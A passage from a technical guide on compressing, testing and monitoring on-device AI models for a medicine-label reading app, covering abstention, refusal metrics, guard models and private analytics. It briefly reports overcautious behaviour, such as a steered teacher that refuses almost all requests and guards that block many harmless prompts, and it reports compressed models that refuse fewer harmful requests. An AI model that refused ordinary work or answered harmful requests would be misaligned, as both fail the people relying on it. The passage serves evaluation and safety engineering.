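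K = log(R / (1 − R)) + log(S / (1 − S))

If a model answers 95 percent of ordinary requests and declines 90 percent of hazardous ones, K, the sum of the natural log-odds of those two rates, is about 5.1. If those rates change to 84 and 97 percent, K stays about the same, so the model has only become more cautious. If the model still answers 95 percent of ordinary requests but declines only 70 percent of hazardous ones, K drops to 3.8.

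Du and colleagues' theory predicts that a teacher with a high K will help its student, but that repeated distillation into much smaller models can erase the ability. They checked the formula against earlier data from a model whose refusal threshold varied, and K stayed roughly constant, but they did not run a distillation experiment. A developer could use the same calculation for legible and illegible labels.

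### Reporting what a student lost

Developers usually report how much of the teacher's test score a distilled model kept. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that they should also publish a "Distillation Loss Statement". It would name the intended use, the abilities that matter for that use, the tests of those abilities, and the losses the developer found or did not measure. For on-device students, Wang's list includes calibration, safety and how well the model works with limited computing power.

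The core of the argument is logical and needs no experiment, since two models can have the same score and differ in everything the score leaves out. The claims about what students actually lose have uneven support:

| Claimed loss | Evidence that Wang cites |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Studies of whether calibration passes from teacher to student, one of them a withdrawn conference submission |
| Abstention | General work on abstention, with no comparison of teachers and students |
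| Refusal | The experiment with multilingual refusals, plus general tests of refusal |

Rath tested abstention directly in experiments published three months later. The results suggest that distillation reduces abstention by a few points more than ordinary training does, and only in students that already abstained reliably.

For the medicine-label app, a developer might state that the student model reads legible doses as well as its teacher, abstains on illegible doses 12 percentage points less often, and has not been tested on glare. A buyer would learn much more from that than from "keeps 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy".

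### The case for compressing a good model

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable to compression. It scored small language models (SLMs) on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 63 to 64 percent at 4 bits, while four models with 0.36 to 0.5 billion weights scored 45 to 52 percent. The 4-bit model takes about 0.8 GB and a 0.5-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes 1 GB, so the larger model did better in slightly less memory.

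In the same paper, distilling Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B raised the smaller model's score from 54.9 to 56.5 percent. The paper credits the more trustworthy teacher for this, but the teacher scored only 55.2 percent. The experiment used one pair of models and had no control trained on the same data without a teacher, so the data alone could have produced the gain.

The average score is also an unreliable guide to whether a model declines when it should, because it leaves out the safety and truthfulness parts of TrustLLM, the test suite it comes from. The 16-bit 1.5B model beat the 7B model by almost 10 points, entirely because of its robustness and fairness scores. Lin and colleagues' AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7 percent, almost the same as the original's 66.1 percent. In Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model, the refusal rate fell by 62 points. The two builds may differ, but the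 average score could not have shown such a drop because it leaves out refusal.

These results are still good evidence that a developer shouldn't choose a very small model just to avoid quantization, but they don't show that the larger model would be better at abstaining when a label is blurred.

### SafeSteer

Distillation can also strengthen refusal if it changes very little else. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes the teacher from the student by adding the refusal direction to the student's internal activity. This teacher refuses almost everything, including harmless requests, so a student that copied it fully would be useless.

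SafeSteer avoids this by limiting what the student copies:

1. Run the teacher on harmless instructions and find the tokens whose probability rises most compared with the original model.
2. Keep the 50 tokens that come up most often.
3. Have the student write eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts.
4. Apply the reverse KL loss to those 50 tokens only.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed, before → after | General ability, before → after |
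|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |

The students kept answering ordinary instructions, so they had not copied the teacher's blanket refusals. The general tests contain few harmless requests that sound alarming, so a developer should add some. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B, the model closest to phone size, was small. Another method, MoCAN, cut that model's rate of successful harmful requests to 2.7 percent but lowered its general score to 57.8.

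SafeSteer doesn't shrink the model, so a developer would apply it before quantization and then test the quantized build. Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention also weakened refusal, so strengthening refusal might change how often a model abstains. The test should therefore include illegible photos.

### Choosing between two models of equal size in memory

A model with 3 billion weights takes 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and one with 1.5 billion takes 1.6 GB at 8.5 bits. A developer with 2 GB available could therefore ship either a larger model at 4 bits or a distilled one with half as many weights at 8 bits. None of these experiments compared two such models on degraded input, so the developer would need to test both.

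| | Larger model at 4 bits | Distilled smaller model at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with | Its own 16-bit original | Its teacher, and the student before distillation if there was one |
| Likely losses | Refusals and abstentions that were already close calls | Habits missing from the training data, and facts that don't fit in fewer weights |
| Extra tests | An 8-bit control and a second 4-bit format | Inputs on which the teacher abstains or errs, and questions with and without an abstention option |
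| Easy to miss | Changes in runtime or cache settings | A chat template that differs between training and the app |

The larger model at 4 bits is usually better to try first than the distilled model. It can store more facts, and losses are easier to trace because it can be compared with its 16-bit original. By an AI judge's labels, refusal rates hardly changed in Kadadekar's llama.cpp builds with at least 4 bits, while distillation with the chat template raised Gemma's rate of harmful replies by 35 points on one test. The distilled model becomes more attractive if the larger one fits only at 3 bits, where Rath and Maliakkal's models stopped abstaining in many more cases.

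Speed may also decide which model to use. Lin and colleagues estimate that on a desktop graphics card, their 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights often takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token as a 16-bit one with 0.5 billion. Most of that time is spent reading the weights from memory. Processing a photo involves more arithmetic, which favors the smaller model, so the developer should time both on the cheapest phone the app supports.

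After calibrating a gate for each model, the developer can run both on the same labeled photos, including illegible ones, and add up the penalties for wrong doses, abstentions and retakes. If the smaller model abstains at the right times, it can have the lower total even though it reads fewer labels.

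## Assembling the release test

The reply a user hears depends on the input checks, the gate, the prompt and the phone's software as well as the model. A release test therefore runs the finished app, in the build that will ship, on inputs like those its users will produce. The developer compares the results with limits set beforehand.

### The test grid

| What varies | Settings | What it shows |
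|---|---|---|
| Build | Full model, shipped build | What compression changed |
| Input | Clean, then at least three severity levels of each kind of damage | Where the app starts to fail |
| Question | Answerable, unanswerable | Whether the app hallucinates or abstains too often |
| Stakes | Low, such as a cough drop's flavor, and high, such as a dose | Whether the stricter threshold works where it matters |

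Four kinds of damage at three levels each, plus clean photos, make 13 input conditions. Combining these with two kinds of question and two levels of stakes gives 52 cells per build. With 300 photos in each cell, the test needs 15,600 runs. Jayaraman's prescription reader took 61 seconds per photo, so one phone at that speed would need 11 days. Most developers will have to divide their photos unevenly, with the largest share going to high-stakes questions that the photo can't answer.

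The severity levels should continue until no evidence is left. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a test of medical vision-language models, uses 14 levels of damage and ends with a black image. It sorts replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then runs each example again without the option to abstain. The second run gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered when it abstained, although removing the option also changes the prompt.

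Damage can make an answerable photo unanswerable, so people have to label the damaged version. The developer can ask three sighted people who haven't seen the original to read the dose. If all three read it correctly, the photo is answerable, and if none can, it is unanswerable. Photos on which they disagree belong in a separate group. BENCH-C instead keeps the original answer at every level of damage.

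A model should not be able to identify the unanswerable questions from an irrelevant feature of their photos. TUBench, an earlier benchmark, includes unanswerable questions made by blanking out cells in pictures of tables. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the pictures could identify the unanswerable items with over 99 percent accuracy. A medicine test has the same flaw if every unanswerable question comes with a photo of the back of the bottle. Asking two questions about each photo, one that the photo answers and one that it doesn't, prevents this.

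Blank images are easy to add to the test because nobody has to label them. Fauzan and Surya found that Gemma 4 E2B showed the same weakness with a plain grey image as with thick fog, abstaining on only 3 percent of yes-or-no questions.

### Five measures of behavior

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Unanswerable items that got a specific answer | All unanswerable items |
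| Over-abstention rate | Answerable items that got no answer | All answerable items |
| Selective risk at fixed coverage | Wrong answers | Answers given, with every build answering the same share |
| Retake success | Retake requests that led to a right answer | All retake requests |
| Needed escalations | Escalations in which the phone was wrong and the larger model right | All escalations |

A lucky guess on an unanswerable item still counts as a hallucination. Asking the user to retake a legible photo counts toward over-abstention, since she didn't get her answer.

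Builds have to be compared at the same coverage because a build can look safer just by answering less. Suppose the full model answers 80 of 100 labels and gets four wrong, while the shipped build answers 60 and gets two wrong. Their selective risks are 5 and 3.3 percent. If the developer raises the full model's threshold until it also answers 60, it might get only one wrong. Its risk would then be 1.7 percent, lower than the shipped build's. The developer should also report the risk at the threshold the app will use, calibrated separately for each build. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* did this at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The error measure stayed under its 10 percent limit each time, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to the number format.

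*AbstentionBench* uses a different pair of measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a phone's model abstains on 90 percent of illegible labels and 10 percent of legible ones. Its precision is 90 percent if half the labels in the test are illegible, but 50 percent if one in ten is. Over-abstention, the share of legible labels on which it abstains, is 10 percent in both tests, so it is easier to compare across tests.

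The developer can measure retake success only by having people hear the instruction and take a second photo. Replacing the blurred photo with its sharp original would assume that every user succeeds. To measure escalations, the developer records both the answer the gate withheld and the larger model's answer. If the withheld answer was right, the user gave up time and privacy unnecessarily. If both answers were wrong, a retake or help from a person would have been better. The developer also sends the larger model a sample of the photos that the phone answered, to find out how many errors the gate should have escalated.

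### What existing benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks can help a developer choose a model, but none covers the whole grid. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 factual questions and penalizes wrong guesses. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds, with each question written to elicit an unsupported claim.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it misses |
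|---|---|---|
| *AbstentionBench* | Abstention on over 35,000 unanswerable text questions, plus answerable ones | Images, sound, 4-bit builds, and models below 7 billion weights |
| MMOOC, by Zhu and colleagues | Answering and abstaining on 41,000 image–question pairs | 4-bit builds, and abstention on damaged images (its one noise check covers answering) |
| *AA-Omniscience* | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions | Images, sound, and questions that have no answer |
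| Mobile set, by Artificial Analysis | Tool use, instructions, facts, science and math in builds of 4 bits or fewer | Images, sound, and a comparison with the full model |
| *MISHAP-Bench*, by Soi and colleagues | Unsupported claims about recordings | 4-bit builds, added noise, and over-abstention |

One of the mobile set's five parts is *AA-Omniscience*. Another has 240 tasks in which none of the available tools fits the request, so the model should decline to act. This part is one of the few published tests of whether a model will abstain instead of acting.

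The results in *AbstentionBench* are a warning against assuming that a more capable model abstains better, though they come from models from 2025 or earlier. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well. Training models to reason step by step lowered their abstention by 24 percent on average, even on math problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts.

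### Scores of phone-sized models

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gives scores for 41 compressed builds as of August 2026. The "declined" column shows how often a model avoided giving a wrong answer to the factual questions it did not get right. The one-minute score counts only what a model can write in 60 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro.

| Build | Average score | One-minute score | Declined | Peak memory |
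|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 79% | 2.3 GB |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 33% | 4.0 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 61 | 14 | 24% or 1% | 6.9 GB |

The source gives 24 and 1 percent for Qwen's two modes but doesn't specify which figure belongs to which mode. Nanbeige and LFM2.5 tie on the average, but Nanbeige gives wrong answers to two thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly, and LFM2.5 to about a fifth. For a medicine app, that difference matters more than the tie. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the two models behind Gemini Nano 4, scored 44 under the one-minute limit with reasoning switched off. Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5, ran the speed and memory measurements, though Artificial Analysis validated the method and did the scoring.

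A high "declined" figure can also come from a model that declines almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' wider leaderboard, at 1 percent, but that number alone can't show whether it abstains at the right times. The factual part of the mobile score is the average of accuracy and the "declined" figure, so a model that never answered would score 50. LFM2.5-2.6B scores lower, because none of the leading models answered more than 15 percent of the questions correctly.

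For images, Zhu and colleagues tested two models with about 2 billion weights. The table averages their results over five kinds of unanswerable question and three kinds of answerable question with a distracting flaw. Each score combines the model's decision with the quality of its explanation.

| Model and question | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, unanswerable | 13.0 | 31.8 | 19.5 |
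| InternVL3-2B, unanswerable | 22.0 | 8.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, answerable | 75.9 | 74.3 | 60.7 |
| InternVL3-2B, answerable | 66.6 | 67.5 | 55.6 |

Both models are far better at answering than at abstaining. Which one abstains better depends on the form of the question, so a developer should test them with the form the app will use. Training on suitable examples raised Qwen's score for explaining its abstentions from 14.5 to 27, but lowered its score on a general image test from 64.2 to 59.0.

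### Compression, damage and abstention together

None of these benchmarks combines compressed builds, degraded input and abstention. Fauzan and Surya measured abstention on degraded input, but only with 16-bit models. Erol tested compressed builds on degraded input but did not measure abstention.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* by Ferdous comes closest to such a test. It ran the same 100 damaged food photos through 16-bit and 4-bit builds of Qwen2-VL-2B. Quantization lowered average accuracy only from 90.4 to 88.8 percent, but the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have shipped a build with a much weaker gate.

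The size of that drop is uncertain because many conditions produced only a few errors and the study tested quantization on a single model. The 4-bit build also gave no confidence in about a third of its replies, often naming only the dish, so the software sometimes measured token probabilities over a different stretch of text. The model had to pick one of four dishes, so the study could simulate a gate but not observe whether the model itself would abstain.

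### How many photos the test needs

When a build makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, so 300 trials without an error put the rate below about 1 percent. A developer who allows a few errors needs more trials to support the same claim, but a good build is then more likely to pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a build with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
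|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

A build twice as good as required would fail the smallest of these tests almost four times out of five. The developer must choose the number of trials in advance, because adding photos until the build passes invalidates the bound.

Comparing the shipped build with the full model takes a different calculation. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for two builds that process the same items. If d is the share of items on which the builds' labels differ and s is the shift the developer wants to detect, the number of items is about

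n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / s²

The first number sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the second sets an 80 percent chance (power) of detecting a real shift. To detect a 5-point shift, the developer needs about 625 prompts if 20 percent of the labels differ and about 310 if 10 percent do. Detecting a 2-point shift takes 1,960 prompts if 10 percent of the labels differ. Labels differed on 8 to 18.5 percent of requests in Kaya's main comparison of 4-bit builds, so 20 percent is a cautious value for planning.

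Many published comparisons are much smaller. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds of a model with 7 billion weights on 67 tasks in Polish. The two builds had different results on 12 tasks, but the overall difference was not significant. By the formula, a test of that size can reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more. It was still large enough to show that the 2-bit build was worse, since that build failed 21 tasks that the 8-bit build completed and completed only one that the 8-bit build failed.

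After the test, the developer can check for a loss with the method in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), *When LLMs get significantly worse*. The method uses only the items on which the builds differ. If the shipped build is no worse, each difference is as likely to favor one build as the other. Suppose the builds differ on 30 photos and the shipped build is worse on 21 of them. A fair coin would give 21 or more heads in 30 tosses only 2.1 percent of the time, so the loss is probably real. A result that isn't significant does not prove that the builds behave alike, so the release sheet below still compares a confidence bound with a limit.

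### How a test can mislead

Synthetic damage can be less uniform than its severity label suggests. Fauzan and Surya found that visibility varied by a factor of six to eight between photos at each of the five standard fog levels, even with the top and bottom tenth excluded. They also found that levels 3 and 4 added the same amount of fog. A developer should include real photos from the intended users in the test. It should also include real recordings, because a result that Nesterenko and colleagues obtained with a synthetic voice did not hold for human speech.

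An automatic judge may make more errors than the app. The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human annotations 88 percent of the time. If such a judge were wrong on 12 percent of replies of either kind, and the app hallucinated on 1 percent of illegible labels, the measured hallucination rate would be about 13 percent. Judges in *MMOOC* agreed with people on 97 percent of abstention decisions, but even with a 3 percent error rate, the measured rate would be about 4 percent. For doses, a short program can check whether the number and unit exactly match the label, and people can read every reply it flags plus a sample of the rest.

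Scoring for correctness alone has a similar problem. Soi and colleagues had people label 1,000 replies from each of two earlier audio benchmarks, and the benchmarks' scorers reported far more hallucination than the people did. The scorers had penalized replies that admitted uncertainty or corrected a false premise.

Replies that stop early can distort a score in either direction. Qwen3.5 9B ran out of tokens on 29 percent of its replies in the mobile set, and Artificial Analysis marks a reply wrong if it ends before the final answer. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a test of image models, an output limit cut off many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies to damaged images before the answer. The test counts only wrong answers as failures, so cut-off replies could make the model look more robust than it is. The release test should use the app's token and time limits and count unfinished replies separately.

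The test software may also behave differently from the phone's. Artificial Analysis lists faults that changed results on mobile software, including chat templates that leave out tool calls and a server setting that divides the space for text without warning. Eight of its 41 builds did not run successfully on an iPhone 17 Pro. Kübler and colleagues report that the same model can give different replies on different hardware, even when it always picks the most probable token. The developer can run a few hundred items on both the phone and the test computer and compare the results item by item. The prompt also has to stay fixed. In the pilot by Zhuang and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed scores on a knowledge test by 2 to 10 points, while 4-bit quantization changed no score by more than 3.2 points.

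Finally, an average can hide a group of inputs on which the app fails. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have almost the same overall hallucination rate.

| Model | Music | Other sounds | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54.4% | 40.4% | 14.7% | 36.5% |

For an app that answers questions about a pharmacist's instructions, only the speech column matters, and there Qwen's rate is almost twice Gemini's.

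### An example release sheet

The sheet below is for the medicine-label assistant, and its numbers are illustrative. A real sheet would start by identifying the weights file, number format, runtime version, prompt, thresholds and phones. The bound is the worst value compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, and a row passes only if its bound is within the limit.

| Check | Limit | Result | Bound | Verdict |
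|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out a dose that is illegible or missing | At most 1% | 2 of 700 (0.3%) | 0.9% | Pass |
| Says there is no alcohol warning when that part is illegible | At most 1% | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Wrong, among legible doses it reads out | At most 5% | 18 of 1,020 (1.8%) | 2.6% | Pass |
| The same, photos with glare only | At most 5% | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 12.7% | **Fail** |
| Legible dose not read out | At most 20% | 180 of 1,200 (15.0%) | 16.8% | Pass |
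| Wrong flavor of cough drop (low stakes) | At most 10% | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 8.3% | Pass |
| First retake leads to a right answer | At least 35% | 96 of 200 (48.0%) | 42.0% | Pass |
| Escalation was needed | At least 30% | 66 of 150 (44.0%) | 37.1% | Pass |
| Change in selective risk from the full model, both answering 85% of legible doses | Rise of at most 2 points | 14 new errors, 8 gone, of 1,020 (+0.6 points) | +1.3 points | Pass |
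| Change in refusals of harmful requests from the full model | Loss of at most 5 points | 21 lost, 13 gained, of 630 (−1.3 points) | −2.8 points | Pass |

The build ships only if every row passes. The developer therefore doesn't have to tighten the bounds to account for the number of rows, because a build that truly breaks one limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that row. But a good build has ten chances to fail by bad luck, so each row needs enough photos to make such failures unlikely.

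This build fails because of glare, a problem that the overall error rate of 1.8 percent does not show. Asking for a retake whenever a photo contains glare would stop those errors but leave 300 of the 1,200 legible doses unread, which is 25 percent and over the limit of 20. The developer could instead look for glare only where it covers the print, or set a stricter threshold for photos with glare. Either change affects several rows, so the developer has to run the whole sheet again with new photos.

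## Guarding and correcting a model that no server watches

A release test covers only the inputs that the developer thought of. Once the app is released, people will ask it other things, and nobody at the company will see the replies. The developer can put a guard model on the phone to block some bad replies, but also needs ways to find and fix what the guard and the gate miss.

### Where a guard sits and what it costs

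A guard can check the user's request before the main model runs, check the reply before the user gets it, or do both. Checking only the request is quicker, because a blocked request needs no further computation. But a guard that reads only the typed request misses anything harmful in an attached photo, and it can't catch a harmful reply to a harmless question. Checking the reply covers both cases, but the app has to hold back the text until the guard has checked it.

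In *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) described an early guard for phones. They started from a language model with about 1 billion weights, removed 4 of its 16 layers and quantized the rest to 4 bits. They also cut the list of tokens it could write from 128,000 to the 20 that a guard needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. The finished model takes up 440 MB.

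Later guards include both larger and smaller models. litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B* is a phone version of a guard from the French company Mistral. It answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image. Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, trained a small classifier that checks only requests. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled an 8-billion-weight guard into several small models that run on ordinary processors.

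| Guard | Memory | Delay per check | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB (file) | Up to 2.5 s to the first token | Motorola Razr |
| LiteLMGuard | – | About 0.135 s | Three Android phones |
| Shieldstral, 4-bit, text | 1.2–1.5 GB | 1.8 s, plus 5.2 s to load | iPhone 17 Pro |
| Shieldstral, 4-bit, images | 2.1 GB | 10–12 s, plus 5.9 s to load | iPhone 17 Pro |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 0.13 GB at 16 bits, calculated | 0.024 s | Desktop processor |
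| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8-bit | 0.5 GB, calculated | 0.13 s | Desktop processor |

Jayaraman's prescription reader already uses 1.9 GB of the roughly 2 GB that an app can rely on, so only a very small classifier would fit beside it. The app could instead unload the main model and load a larger guard, which adds several seconds to each reply. If the guard runs out of memory or time, the developer's safe choice is to block the reply.

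### How much guards catch

da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested their models on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, many of which were chosen because they looked harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before quantization | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 73.6% | 4.8% |

All three models let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, so a guard 16 times the size of the Qwen model would not have solved the problem. They rated most of the missed prompts safe rather than putting them in the wrong harm category.

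da Cruz Filho and colleagues also report that more than 98 percent of blocked prompts were harmful, but this is because harmful prompts made up nine tenths of the test. Suppose 1 percent of an app's requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, the Qwen model would block 71 of the 100 harmful ones and about 380 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. Ordinary requests look less suspicious than the harmless prompts in the test, so the real share should be lower.

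LiteLMGuard blocked 94 percent of harmful prompts on average, and Nakka and colleagues report that it cut unsafe replies by at least 87 percent. The tests included no harmless prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. When the guard misses a harmful request, the outcome depends on the main model. The guard missed 6 of 50 plainly worded harmful requests. Three models that rarely refused anything answered all six, while Google's Gemma answered none.

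When asked broadly whether each of 200 texts was unsafe, Shieldstral caught about 96 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged about 27 of the 100 safe ones, so 22 percent of its alarms were false. A narrower question may give fewer false alarms, so the developer should test the exact wording the app will use.

The way a guard produces its score also affects how well a developer can limit false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives a score directly with one that reasons first. The reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the cutoff. The paper reports that with false alarms limited to 1 percent, this guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

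### Guards are compressed too, and see the same bad input

A guard model that runs on a phone is also compressed. The 4-bit Shieldstral gave the same verdict as the original model on at least 97.5 percent of texts, and all the verdicts that changed had been borderline. Running the 8-bit build on a different processor in the same device changed its scores more than going from 8 to 4 bits did. litert-community therefore recommends setting the threshold on the processor that the app will use.

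Meta's compressed guard had a higher false alarm rate than the uncompressed 1-billion-weight version in six of the eight non-English languages that Fedorov and colleagues tested. The rate rose from 1.2 to 7.2 percent in French and from 6.0 to 13.5 percent in German. In English, it fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.4 percent.

There is little evidence on how guards handle degraded images. The closest test for Shieldstral covers distortion by the phone's software, which stretches images into the square shape the guard needs. On 100 images, stretching lowered F1, a score that combines missed harm and false alarms, by 8.5 points, while adding black borders to make the image square lowered it by only 3. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that random noise alone did not make another image guard label content unsafe. That result is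 reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show that the guard still recognizes a harmful image through noise or blur.

A guard that reads transcripts depends on the speech recognizer. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two versions of Whisper made noticeably more mistakes on unsafe speech about self-harm than on most other kinds of unsafe speech, so a text guard would get a worse transcript where a miss could be most serious. Even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change a guard's verdict, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that small guards were less consistent across rewordings than large ones.

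Training a guard on transcripts with typical recognition errors can help. *AudioGuard* (2026) made such transcripts by turning its training text into synthetic speech and back into text, and the guard's average accuracy on speech rose from 91.7 to 94.8 percent. The gain may differ for human voices, since synthetic speech misled Nesterenko and colleagues about their own system.

In the release test, the developer should run harmful photos and recordings through the guard at each level of degradation. Checking the model's reply as well gives some protection against harmful content, because the reply is clean text however degraded the input was.

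### Finding failures without reading anyone's photos

Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, list things that a maker can't learn just from knowing that a model is running. For example, the model may be less accurate in the lighting common in one region, or may become less accurate as people's language changes.

The simplest remedy is a button that lets the user report a bad answer and choose whether to attach the photo. A report with the photo gives the maker a complete example, but users can only report errors they notice. A blind user can't check most readings, so the app could offer to include the photo when a pharmacist or relative later corrects a reading.

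The maker can also give phones to paid testers who agree to share everything. People can then label the photos and find confident errors that no user would report. But the maker needs about 30,000 photos to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one photo in 10,000. A hundred testers who each take ten photos a day would need a month to take that many.

Federated analytics covers far more phones by collecting only totals. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the system that Google uses for Recorder, a transcription app on Pixel phones. For the label reader, it could work like this:

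1. Each phone records whether it answered, abstained or asked for a retake, and whether the photo was dark or blurred.
2. It encrypts this record and specifies which programs may process it.
3. A sealed area of a server, designed so that even its operator can't look inside, decrypts the record and limits how much any one phone can add to the totals.
4. The program adds up the records, adds random noise to the totals and removes groups that are too small.
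5. The maker receives only the noisy totals.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the totals can reveal about one contributor. Apart from a very small allowance, any result can be at most e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives an example from Google's Recorder with ε = 1, which makes the factor about 2.7.

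Adding noise on each phone makes the count much less accurate than adding it on the server. Suppose 100,000 phones each report whether their last photo needed a retake. If the server adds suitable noise to the total, the typical error at ε = 1 is between one and two phones. If each phone instead gives the wrong answer 27 percent of the time, the maker can correct for this on average, but the typical error is about 300, too large to detect a problem on 40 phones. However, the second method doesn't require the user to trust the sealed area, because the server receives only randomized answers.

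Sealed hardware has known weaknesses. Gascón and Raykova describe a newer system that adds up the encrypted records before decrypting anything. Google plans to use it for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone, so its engineers can adjust thresholds and send out better classifiers.

### What private totals miss

Differential privacy is designed to hide rare events. Apple uses it to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji, among users who have agreed to share analytics. Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. If the label reader misread one uncommon drug on 15 phones, a system like this would not find the drug's name.

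The maker can do better by listing the possible groups in advance, such as all the drug names it cares about. Cheu and colleagues' system supports such fixed lists, and it doesn't need to remove small groups when it uses them. A count of 15 would then be visible through the server's noise, though the maker would have to think of the right groups to list.

A more serious limit is that a phone can count only what it can detect. Google's *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements* reports that private totals helped the company find the causes of crashes in Google Home, its app for smart-home devices. A phone can detect that an app has crashed, but not that a model has misread 0.5 mg as 5 mg. Totals can show a sudden rise in abstentions or retakes, but a build that becomes confidently wrong may look better because it requests fewer retakes.

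A larger model in the sealed area could check some of the phone's answers. In Recorder, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model already sorts transcripts by topic there, and Lagzdin and Ramage write that a model could also grade the summaries made on the phone. For medicine labels, the larger model could count how often its reading differed from the phone's. This requires uploading encrypted photos, so the app should ask the user first. The check would also miss errors that both models make.

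### Updates, withdrawal and phones that never connect

Once the maker knows about a fault, the smallest correction is usually the quickest to deliver. A stricter gate threshold or a new list of blocked phrases takes a few kilobytes, while new weights can take more than a gigabyte. Shieldstral reads its safety policy as ordinary text, so a maker can change what the guard looks for without replacing the model. Any of these changes can create new errors, so the maker should repeat the affected parts of the release test and send the update to a small share of phones first.

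If no quick fix is safe, the maker should switch off the part that fails. The app could stop reading doses but keep reading drug names and food packaging. The maker has to build this switch in advance. An app that uses the phone's built-in model needs one too, because its developer can't repair that model.

Some phones will never receive the correction. Suppose 2 percent of a million phones never update, each reads five doses a month, and the fault affects one dose in a thousand. Those 20,000 phones would still get 100 doses wrong each month.

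The maker can limit this by having the app check for safety notices whenever it connects, and stop reading doses if it goes too long without a check, say 60 days. But this would cut off people with poor connections, who may most need an offline reader. The app should warn them well before the deadline, and the maker should choose a longer period if users would otherwise have to guess.

### Apple's news summaries

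Apple's suspension of its AI news summaries is one example of such a correction. In late 2024, iPhones began combining several notifications into one short summary. In December, a summary of BBC News notifications falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps.

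Apple had tuned a compressed model with about 3 billion weights to write the summaries, and it ran on the phone. The input was clean text, so neither blur nor noise caused the error. But the model had very little text to work with and had to compress several unrelated headlines into a line or two.

The BBC could spot the mistake because it knew what its headlines said. Private totals would probably have missed it, since the false sentence was unusual and nothing would have led the phones to count it as a failure. When a phone misreads a medicine label for someone who is alone, nobody who knows what the label says is there to notice the error.

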